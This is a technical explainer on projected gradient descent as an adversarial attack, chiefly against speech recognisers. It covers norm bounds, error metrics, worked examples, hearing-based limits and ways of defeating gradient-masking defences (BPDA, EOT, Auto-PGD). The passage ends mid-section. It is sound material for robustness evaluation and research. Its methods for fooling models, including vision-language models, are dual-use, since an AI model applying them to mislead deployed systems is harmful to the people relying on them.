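# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial attack, offline and online

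## Perturbations, bounds and error rates

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the network's output wrong. The change might be a faint pattern on a photograph or a hiss under a recording, and the altered input looks or sounds much the same to a person. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to compute such a change, follows the network's gradients in many small steps and keeps the change within a fixed size. PGD needs the whole input before it can start, so for speech or video that is still arriving, researchers use an online version that computes the change using recent input and adds it to what comes next.

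Most people who run these attacks want to measure how robust a model is. Random testing is bad at this because it is unlikely to find rare failures, whereas an attack searches for them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

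Other researchers make models more robust by training them on attacked inputs labelled with the correct answers. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) did this with speech recognisers in three languages. The average word error rate (roughly, the share of words the recogniser gets wrong) fell from 92.6% to 42.8% under attack, but rose from 16.4% to 20.3% on clean speech. This kind of training usually causes some loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

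An adversarial attack can also protect the person using it. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) describes a method meant to stop nearby devices from transcribing people's conversations by playing a quiet sound that disrupts speech recognition but that people can ignore. The difference between offline and online PGD matters most for speech, because the attacker doesn't have a sentence until someone has said it.

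### From a model to an attack

A trained network is a function f. Its input is an audio clip, represented as a vector x with one number per sample, so a two-second clip at the common rate of 16,000 samples per second has 32,000 numbers. A loss function L(f(x), y) compares the output with the correct answer y and is large when the output is poor. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which back-propagation computes by applying the chain rule layer by layer, backwards from the loss.

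An attack keeps the weights fixed and extends the same calculation one step further back, to the input. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each audio sample, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that sample's value increased slightly.

Projected gradient descent requires every stage between the waveform and the loss to be differentiable. DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that many attack papers use, turns the waveform into frames of spectral features and then outputs a probability for every character in every frame. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a version that uses 50 frames per second. They differentiated through the whole chain, including feature extraction, back to the raw samples.

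DeepSpeech trains with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced this loss for sequences whose labels carry no timing. It is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all frame-by-frame labellings that reduce to the transcript after merging repeated characters and then dropping blanks. Whisper, OpenAI's newer recogniser, uses ordinary cross-entropy on each successive piece of text, and the attack works the same way on either loss.

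With those pieces in place the attack is a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the norm bound, the largest size the perturbation may have. This is the usual notation, but Chiquier and colleagues write α for the perturbation and use δ for a delay.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single expression:

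min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights of f and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is adversarial training, the search for weights that keep the loss low even after the attack has done its work. For a deep network nobody can normally compute the inner maximum exactly. Any practical attack returns some allowed δ, and the loss at that δ is a floor under the worst case. A failed attack therefore shows that this attack failed, and a good deal more work has to go into showing that no other would succeed.

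### What the attacker wants and knows

The problem above is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong output counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an output t and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and made DeepSpeech transcribe each recording as exactly each of its ten phrases. They could also choose silence as the target, so that DeepSpeech transcribed nothing.

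One objection to untargeted attacks on speech is that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. That is fair if the attack causes only one misspelling, but later untargeted attacks ruin most of the words in a sentence, which is enough for a speaker who only wants to prevent a usable transcript. Untargeted attacks are also much easier. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran the untargeted attack on Whisper for 200 steps. They gave the targeted attack up to 2,000 steps, and its success rate still ranged from 53% to 100% across Whisper models, on only 17 sentences.

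The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, as plain PGD requires. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box attacks more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, which PGD does not need. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. The two main workarounds are to send the model many queries and estimate from the answers which changes make it perform worse, and to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers.

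Whether an adversarial perturbation transfers from one model to another depends heavily on how the two are related. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) notes that perturbations added to the waveform often transfer poorly to black-box recognisers. In contrast, Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on public models and applied them, without any queries, to private versions that had been further trained on one language. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, which adversarial training later reduced.

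An earlier comparison explains the disagreement. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) took perturbations made for one speech recogniser and tested them on another. The word error rate reached 80% when both models derived from the same pretrained network, but only 14% when they had different architectures and no shared parts, compared with 5% on clean speech. A black-box result therefore means little without knowing what the source and target models have in common.

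Carlini and colleagues recommend evaluating models with white-box attacks, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. Surviving a black-box attack does not prove that a model would survive a white-box one.

### Norm bounds and signal-to-noise ratio

Nearly all of this literature measures the perturbation δ with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets each audio sample change by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Bounding it limits the total energy of δ but lets the attack concentrate that energy, for example on one syllable.

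A fixed ε is a large change to a murmur and a tiny one to a shout, so speech researchers often fix the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and work out ε for each utterance. The definition is

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), in decibels.

Since x and δ have the same number of samples, the ratio of their norms is also the ratio of their root-mean-square (RMS) values. Take an SNR of 20 dB. Then log₁₀ of the ratio is 1 and the ratio is 10: the perturbation's RMS is one tenth of the speech's, and its energy one hundredth. At 40 dB the RMS is one hundredth and the energy one ten-thousandth. Going the other way, the ℓ2 bound for a chosen SNR is ε = ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20). (In their comparison of recognisers Olivier and Raj print the SNR formula with the 20 inside the logarithm. It is a slip, and their conversion to ε is correct.)

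According to the same comparison, 20 dB roughly corresponds to noise that does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB to noise that is nearly imperceptible, although human hearing does not follow these norms well.

An SNR can also set an ℓ∞ bound. Nafez and colleagues wanted at least 27 dB, so they set ε to the speech's RMS divided by 10^(27/20), or about 22. A perturbation's RMS cannot exceed its largest absolute entry, so this guarantees the 27 dB. The ℓ∞ rule is stricter than the SNR requirement, because a perturbation at 27 dB can have individual peaks well above that ε. The bound is the same in the pauses as in the words, and they attribute the slight loss of sound quality mainly to a faint hiss in the pauses.

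Decibel figures from different papers may not be comparable. Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech, which gives negative numbers; their first attack averaged −31 dB. Chiquier and colleagues report no decibels, but they set ε to 0.008 times the speech's peak, which is −42 dB on Carlini and Wagner's scale. Converting that to an SNR requires the ratio of the speech's peak to its RMS. If the ratio is ten and the perturbation is at full size on every sample, the perturbation's RMS is 0.08 times the speech's and the SNR is 22 dB. Reading "−42 dB" as an SNR of 42 dB would therefore underestimate the perturbation's energy by a factor of 100.

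Changes this small can do so much damage because their effects on the loss add up across samples. If gᵢ are the entries of the input gradient, a small δ changes the loss by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the best attack moves every sample by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. (Under an ℓ2 bound, the best δ points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂.) If all 32,000 gradient entries for the two-second clip had the same size g, the ℓ∞ attack would raise the loss by 32,000 · εg. The effects of random noise of the same loudness would mostly cancel, so it would typically change the loss by only √32,000 · εg, or about 179 · εg, and would be as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

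Real networks are not linear, so PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, but measurements also show a gap between random noise and adversarial perturbations. On one mid-sized English Whisper model, Olivier and Raj found that white noise as loud as the speech (0 dB) produced a word error rate of 40.3%. PGD produced 39.3% at 40 dB, with a ten-thousandth of the white noise's energy.

### Word and character errors

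Word error rate (WER) is the usual score for a recogniser, and so for an attack on one. Line the output up with the correct transcript so as to need the fewest edits, count the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divide by the number N of words in the correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says "nobody understands" and the recogniser outputs "no body under stands". None of the output words matches a spoken word. The fewest edits that turn the spoken words into the output are two substitutions and two insertions, so the WER is 4/2, or 200%.

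Word error rate can exceed 100% only if the recogniser inserts extra words. Each word in the correct transcript can be substituted or deleted, but not both, so those two errors together never exceed N, while insertions have no limit. Nafez and colleagues attribute their scores above 100% to "insertion/deletion errors", but deletions can't raise the rate above 100%. Such scores are common under attack, and their highest was 171%, for a multilingual model on Portuguese.

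The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters in place of words. The only errors in the example above are two extra spaces against 18 characters, including spaces, so the CER is 11%. A transcript can be fully readable even when its WER is 200%.

Chiquier and colleagues added a language model, which steers the output towards real English words, to DeepSpeech and expected it to help against their attack. The WER rose from 80.2% to 87.6%, while the CER fell from 51.4% to 49.0%. They found in the transcripts that the language model was splitting garbled words into pairs of real ones.

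PGD maximises the loss rather than either error rate. A tiny change to one audio sample usually leaves the transcript unchanged, so an error count has no useful gradient. The loss corresponds only loosely to the number of errors. Carlini and Wagner noticed that if a recogniser already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", lowering the CTC loss also makes the A more like an A, even though it is already correct. A loss that ignores correct letters reduced their average perturbation from −31 to −38 dB, but the results were then reliable only against the simplest way of decoding the network's output into text.

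The scores can also rank attacks in the wrong order. An attack that makes the recogniser write nothing produces only deletions, so WER and CER are both exactly 100%. That is the best possible result for someone trying to keep a conversation private, but its WER is lower than that of an attack that turns "nobody understands" into "no body under stands".

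## Running projected gradient descent on a complete input

Projected gradient descent takes small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and whenever a step leads outside the bound, it moves the perturbation back to the nearest allowed point. It is called "descent" because optimisation methods conventionally minimise, and Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss.

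### The algorithm

The attacker needs an input x, its correct output y, a norm bound ε, a step size α and a number of steps K.

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ, either zero or a random point within the bound.
2. Run the model on x + δ and compute the loss. This is the forward pass.
3. Back-propagate from the loss to the input to get the gradient g.
4. Move δ by a step of size α in an uphill direction.
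5. If δ is now outside the bound, project it back.
6. Go back to the forward pass. After K steps, return the δ that had the highest loss along the way.

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the step and the projection together are

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε).

The sign function turns each entry of g into +1, −1 or 0, so every sample moves by α or stays put. The clip sets any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Under an ℓ2 bound, the attack instead uses

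δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂, and then δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂).

Dividing the gradient by its norm gives a step of length α. The second part shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer than that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), defines projection as finding the allowed point at the smallest Euclidean distance. Clipping and rescaling both fit this definition. Suppose a step has taken a two-entry perturbation to (3, 4) and ε is 2.5. Clipping returns (2.5, 2.5). The ℓ2 projection halves the vector, because its length is 5, and returns (1.5, 2). Rescaling keeps the direction of the perturbation, while clipping can change it.

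The sum x + δ must also be a valid input. If a recording's samples lie between −1 and 1, the attack clips x + δ to that range. Clipping can only bring entries of δ closer to zero, so the norm bound still holds. Saving the result can break the bound, because 16-bit audio and 8-bit images hold only whole numbers and ordinary rounding may push an entry of δ slightly past ε. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, rounded every pixel towards its original value instead, which can't enlarge the perturbation. Of the three rounding rules they tried, this one worked best in the attack competition they won.

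The attack keeps the best perturbation because the last one may be worse than an earlier one. A sign step has a fixed size, so it overshoots near a peak. K steps produce K perturbations besides the starting one, and scoring the last takes one extra forward pass. On speech, the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause the most word errors, so an attacker who cares about word error rate can decode a transcript at every step and keep the perturbation with the highest word error rate. Researchers should report which rule they used to choose the perturbation.

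### Why the step uses the sign

When the loss is linear in the input, the sign of the gradient gives the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ bound. A deep network's loss is nearly linear over a small enough step, so the sign also gives the best small step. In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues generalize the rule to other norms: among all steps of size α, the attack takes the one with the largest inner product with the gradient g. That step is α · sign(g) under the ℓ∞ norm and α · g/‖g‖₂ under the ℓ2 norm.

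The sign step and the ℓ2 step can differ a great deal. For a gradient of (3, 0.01) and a step size of 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, 0.1) and the ℓ2 step is about (0.1, 0.0003). An ℓ∞ bound limits each entry separately, so changing the second entry adds a small gain without reducing how far the first can move. An ℓ2 bound limits the sum of the squared changes, so changing one entry leaves less room for the others, and the attack changes most the entries where the gradient is largest.

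Taking the sign of the gradient also "makes the choice of the step size simpler", which is the reason Mądry and colleagues give for doing it. Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies the gradient by 100, and a step proportional to the gradient grows with it, but the sign does not change. A sign step of 0.001 moves each sample by 0.001 whatever the model or the loss, so the attacker can choose α as a fraction of ε.

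### From FGSM to PGD

The sign step came first and the loop around it later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size step from the clean input:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Earlier attacks used a slow optimiser, and Goodfellow and colleagues wanted an attack fast enough to run during training. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass. It finds the worst allowed perturbation exactly for logistic regression, because the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum. Their logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of clean images of handwritten 3s and 7s, and 99% after FGSM had changed the pixels by up to a quarter of their range.

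On a deep network, the gradient at the clean input may be a poor predictor of the loss a full ε away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore applied the sign step repeatedly with a small step size, and clipped every pixel to within ε of its original value after each step. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, and each step changed them by 1. The attack ran for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 20 for ε = 16. The researchers chose this rule heuristically, so that a pixel could reach the edge of the allowed range without the experiments becoming too slow.

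Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest bound they tried, ε = 2, but larger bounds hardly lowered it further until ε passed 32. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an error rate of 63 to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32. The iterative attack did better than FGSM for bounds below 48, although it too stopped improving as the bound grew. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, which subtracts the sign step instead of adding it. They targeted the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability, so that it labelled dogs as aeroplanes instead of as other breeds of dog.

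Mądry and colleagues recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent, a much older method for constrained optimisation. They started it from a random point within the bound, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had started from the clean image. On one adversarially trained classifier of small colour photographs, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% under FGSM. Seven steps of PGD reduced it to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated the classifier's accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

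Their printed formula takes the gradient at the original input x, but the attack needs the gradient at the current perturbed input. If the formula were followed literally, every step would use the same gradient signs, and after enough steps the attack would reach the same result as FGSM, with many times the computation.

PGD is still the usual first attack on new kinds of model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used it on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two language models that answer questions about images. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

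### A worked example with two variables

Take an input with only two entries and suppose that the loss, as a function of the perturbation, is

L = δ₁ + δ₂ − 3δ₁δ₂,

with each entry between −1 and 1, so ε = 1. The gradient is (1 − 3δ₂, 1 − 3δ₁). Raising either entry a little from zero increases the loss, but once both are large and positive the product term outweighs the gain. The highest loss in the square is 3, at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

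At zero the gradient is (1, 1), so FGSM jumps to (1, 1). A linear loss with that gradient would rise from 0 to 2 at this point, but the actual loss is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which leaves the attacker worse off than with no perturbation.

PGD from zero with a step size of 0.25 moves first to (0.25, 0.25). The gradient there is (0.25, 0.25), still positive, so the next step goes to (0.5, 0.5). The gradient at that point is (−0.5, −0.5), so the attack steps back to (0.25, 0.25). It alternates between these two points for as long as it runs. Their losses are 0.3125 and 0.25, so an attack that keeps the best perturbation reaches a loss of 0.3125, about a tenth of the maximum possible loss.

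Starting from (0.4, 0.1), the same attack with the same step size reaches the maximum in five steps:

| Step | Gradient before the step | After the sign step | After clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.38 |
| 1 | (0.7, −0.2) | (0.65, −0.15) | (0.65, −0.15) | 0.79 |
| 2 | (1.45, −0.95) | (0.9, −0.4) | (0.9, −0.4) | 1.58 |
| 3 | (2.2, −1.7) | (1.15, −0.65) | (1, −0.65) | 2.30 |
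| 4 | (2.95, −2) | (1.25, −0.9) | (1, −0.9) | 2.80 |
| 5 | (3.7, −2) | (1.25, −1.15) | (1, −1) | 3.00 |

Clipping first takes effect in the third step, where it holds δ₁ at 1 while δ₂ keeps changing, so reaching the bound in one entry doesn't end the search in the others. In a recording, thousands of samples may be at the bound while the rest are still changing.

The run from zero fails because the two entries start equal and, by symmetry, always have equal gradients, so they stay equal. Among perturbations with equal entries, the best loss is 1/3, at (1/3, 1/3), and a smaller step size would only bring the attack closer to that point. A random start almost always gives the entries different values, which is one reason to run PGD several times from different starts.

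Breaking the tie is not always enough, though. From (0.3, 0.2) with a step size of 0.25, both gradients are positive, so the attack moves to (0.55, 0.45), where both are negative, and then back to (0.3, 0.2). The gradient at (0.3, 0.2) is (0.4, 0.1), four times as large for δ₁ as for δ₂, but the sign step moves both by the same amount. If the attack adds 0.25 times the raw gradient instead, the two entries drift apart and it reaches (1, −1) in seven steps. A sign step of 0.05 also escapes the cycle, because after one step δ₁ is above 1/3 and δ₂ is below it, so their gradients have opposite signs.

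Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Rethinking PGD Attack* that taking the sign discards useful information about the gradient's magnitude, as it does in this toy example. In their experiments, a version that uses the raw gradient outperformed PGD without extra computation. The sign is a convenient default, but a model that resists sign steps may still be vulnerable to another update rule.

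### Settings for a recording

To attack a recogniser with PGD, the attacker chooses a loss, a transcript, a bound, a step size and a number of steps. For example, Chiquier and colleagues chose these settings for offline PGD, in which the attacker has the whole recording, when they used it as one of the comparisons for their live attack.

The loss should measure the failure the attacker wants. Chiquier and colleagues maximised DeepSpeech's own training loss, CTC, which is the natural first choice for a recogniser. The choice can be harder for other audio models. Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked networks that remove background noise from speech, and wanted the output to be unintelligible. When they maximised the mean squared error, the attack often succeeded by making the network leave the noise in, while the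 words stayed clear. When they used neural networks that rate speech quality as the loss, the attack produced noise that fooled the rating network. They settled on a differentiable formula for intelligibility.

Computing the CTC loss requires a transcript, and Chiquier and colleagues used the correct one. This is available in a robustness evaluation because test recordings come with transcripts. An attacker in the field can instead run the recogniser on the clean recording and use its output, including any mistakes. If the recogniser is accurate, the two transcripts give nearly the same loss.

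Chiquier and colleagues set the bound at 0.008 times the speech's peak, so ε is 0.004 for a recording with a peak of 0.5. They ran ten steps, each 20% of the bound, or 0.0008 here. If δ starts at zero, the first step moves nearly every sample of δ to +0.0008 or −0.0008. A sample whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the bound at the fifth step. The sixth would take it to 0.0048, but clipping returns it to 0.004. If the sign then reverses, the sample moves back toward zero.

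The step size multiplied by the number of steps is the farthest that one entry of the input can move, so comparing this product with ε is a quick check on any PGD settings.

| Attack | Bound ε | Step size | Steps | Farthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet photographs | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, small photographs, in training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε |
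| Mądry and colleagues, small photographs, hardest test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5ε |
| Chiquier and colleagues, speech | 0.008 × peak | 0.2ε | 10 | 2ε |

If an attack starts at zero, its steps must add up to at least ε to use the whole bound. If it starts at a random point, they must add up to 2ε for an entry to be able to cross from one edge to the other. Chiquier and colleagues took ten steps, each 20% of the bound, which is just enough to cross it but leaves no steps for correcting a move in the wrong direction. They also adversarially trained DeepSpeech with a three-step attack. If those steps were also 20% of the bound and δ started at zero, the perturbations in training never exceeded 60% of the bound.

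Traveling far enough is only a minimum requirement. In a comparison from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), PGD with fixed step sizes soon stopped improving, while a version that adapts its step size reached higher losses. Convergence tests are needed to check whether a particular attack has run for long enough.

Chiquier and colleagues also attacked a recogniser behind a denoiser, a network that cleans the audio before the recogniser receives it. They ran 30 steps, each with a forward pass through the denoiser and the recogniser, then back-propagation through both to the waveform. An attack that ignored the denoiser would follow the gradient of the recogniser alone, not that of the combined system.

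Every gradient in these attacks depends on the complete recording, because the loss is computed over the whole transcript. The perturbation on the first word therefore depends on the rest of the sentence.

### What the attack clips

Chiquier and colleagues write that PGD adds the gradient, multiplied by a step size, to the perturbation, and projects the sum back "by clipping if the gradient exceeds the designated range". The last phrase is misleading because the gradient can be any size. The accumulated perturbation, which is the sum of all the steps so far, has to stay within the range, and their own constraint is on the perturbation's norm.

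The difference matters when reimplementing the attack from the text. If the code limited each update to ε but never clipped the sum, ten updates of 0.2ε could add up to 2ε, which is 6 dB over the bound, and thirty could add up to 6ε, almost 16 dB over. The attack would look stronger than it is because its perturbation would be louder than the bound allows.

Their description also does not mention taking the sign of the gradient. A step size of 20% of the bound makes sense with the sign, because each step then moves every sample by exactly that amount. Multiplying the raw gradient by 0.0008 could give a step of almost any size. The sign version is the sensible reading, but anyone repeating the experiment should state that they assumed it.

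Similar slips are common in print. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the formula for the iterative attack clips the individual step, which has no effect because the step is already smaller than ε. Lecture slides by Chan (2020) limit each new image to a small distance from the previous one and to valid pixel values, but not to a fixed distance from the original, so the total change can grow with every step. Wu and colleagues' ℓ2 formula clips only to the pixel range. This did them no harm because their competition rewarded small perturbations instead of fixing a bound, but a robustness evaluation needs the missing projection.

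You can catch all of these mistakes by measuring the norm of the difference between the saved adversarial input and the original.

### Bounds based on hearing

A fixed ε can leave an audible hiss in the pauses, so some speech attacks use limits that vary with the recording. They rely on auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds close to it in pitch or time inaudible. For example, a tone at 1,000 Hz can hide a weaker one at 990 Hz.

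Schwarzer and colleagues built such limits into PGD by changing the projection. A short-time Fourier transform splits audio into brief overlapping frames and gives the strength and phase of each frequency in each frame. From the original recording they computed a masking threshold θ, in decibels, for every combination of frame and frequency. After each gradient step they measured the perturbation's level P at the same frame and frequency and multiplied that component by

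min(1, 10^((θ − P)/20)).

The step leaves a component below its threshold unchanged. If a component is 6 dB above its threshold, the step roughly halves its amplitude, which brings it down to the threshold, and keeps its phase the same. This is like clipping each sample to ε, except that the limit applies to frequencies and is different for each one. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that the step may not return the nearest allowed waveform, so it is not strictly a projection, but it does return an allowed one, which is enough for the attack to continue.

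They also include masking over time in their thresholds, assuming that a sound can hide others for up to 100 milliseconds after it and up to 20 milliseconds before it. Because of the masking before a sound, the limit at a given moment depends on sound that comes slightly later, which is not a problem when the recording is complete.

Listeners in earlier studies could still detect perturbations that met thresholds of this kind, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered all their thresholds by 12 dB, a factor of about four in amplitude. They then tested a still stricter limit on 15 audio and multimedia researchers, who had to say which of two clips, one attacked and one clean, matched a third. The average score was 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. With 15 people and 12 pairs of clips, that doesn't rule out that some listeners could hear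 some of the perturbations. Attacks using plain ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds on the frequency components needed louder and more audible perturbations to do the same damage.

The attack added the raw gradient rather than its sign, and ran for 5,000 to 20,000 steps depending on the model, whereas Chiquier and colleagues used ten. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried FGSM, but it performed less well.

Playing the perturbation through a loudspeaker makes the projection harder. The attack controls only the sound that leaves the loudspeaker, but the limit applies to the sound that reaches the listener, after the room has added echoes. No simple formula then gives an allowed perturbation. One of the methods that Schwarzer and colleagues tried in simulated rooms uses gradient descent to reduce the total amount by which the echoing perturbation exceeds its thresholds until it reaches zero, so every step of the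 attack contains a second optimisation. They also had to relax the limit, lowering the thresholds by 6 dB instead of 12, and a slight crackle became audible.

A hearing-based limit and an ℓ∞ bound each allow perturbations that the other forbids. Masking allows a perturbation under a loud vowel that may be many times larger than ε, but it allows almost none in silence, where the ℓ∞ bound still allows the full ε. A recogniser that withstands an attack under one limit may therefore still fail against an attack under the other, even if the two perturbations have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

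## Checking that the attack is as strong as it can be

PGD owes much of its reputation to an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result of an attack depends on its starting point. They used five images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the bound and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

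The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points within the bound. The loss seems to have many separate peaks of nearly the same height, so it makes little difference which one PGD reaches.

Mądry and colleagues extrapolated from ten small images to conjecture that no attack relying only on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They call such an attacker a first-order adversary, because gradients are first derivatives. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other attack of this type. They accepted that a few isolated, much higher peaks might exist, but argued that gradient attacks would have trouble finding them.

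Attacks that reach similar losses can produce different numbers of errors. On the adversarially trained digit classifier, robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) was 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. An image counts as misclassified if any of the 20 runs succeeds, and a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the classifier's prediction.

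"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported lowest robust accuracies under white-box attacks of 89.3% on digits and 45.8% on photographs. With AutoAttack, a later set of four attacks, the figures were 88.50% and 44.04%. The comparison is not exact, because the networks in the later test had slightly lower clean accuracy. Still, after years of work on stronger attacks, the original figures were too high by less than two percentage points. On the digits, the strongest single attack used no gradients, a case that the conjecture does not cover.

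### Defences that hide their gradients

PGD can fail on a model whose gradients are zero, random or misleading, even if many damaging perturbations exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients of this kind, and new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the other two defences, and its claims held up.

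Some defences put a step that has no useful derivative in front of the model. An audio example would be rounding each sample to one of a few levels. The output of the rounding stays constant until a sample crosses into the next level, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD doesn't move. Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real rounding on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the rounding is g and g(x) is close to x, the simplest replacement is the identity function:

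∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

The attack computes the gradient at the rounded input and applies it to the unrounded one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the replacement on the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

A defence may also add random noise or apply a random transformation, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws before each step, so that the attack increases the average loss rather than the loss for a single draw.

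Other defences first clean the input by running an optimisation loop. Back-propagating through the loop can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can instead write the input as x = h(z), where h produces only inputs that the cleaning step leaves unchanged, and search over z. This lets the attacker compute the gradient without back-propagating through the loop.

### Step sizes that stall the attack

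PGD can also underperform on a model with nothing to hide. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein traced many poor results to a fixed step size and an unsuitable loss. Their version of the attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it goes:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, which is the full width of the range allowed to each entry.
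2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current δ, including the projection, to reach a trial point z.
3. Move to δ + 0.75(z − δ) + 0.25(δ − δ_previous), and project again. The last term is momentum, which carries over part of the previous move.
4. Keep a record of the perturbation with the highest loss so far.
5. At each checkpoint, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
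6. After halving η, return to the best perturbation found so far and continue from there.

The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attacker chooses only the number of steps.

The earlier two-variable example shows why halving helps. With a step size of 0.25, PGD alternated endlessly between (0.3, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.45). Only half the steps raised the loss, which is below the 75% threshold. If we ignore momentum, the attack then halves its step size and restarts from (0.3, 0.2), the better of the two points. It moves to (0.425, 0.325), then (0.55, 0.2), and reaches the maximum at (1, −1) after twelve steps.

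### Losses that vanish

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The model computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities. The gradient of the loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

If the model is almost certain of the correct answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit is 10 higher than the other. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005, which causes no trouble because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Multiplying both logits by 20 doesn't change the model's answer for any input, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the gap is now 200 and the wrong class's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷,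 which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays where it is.

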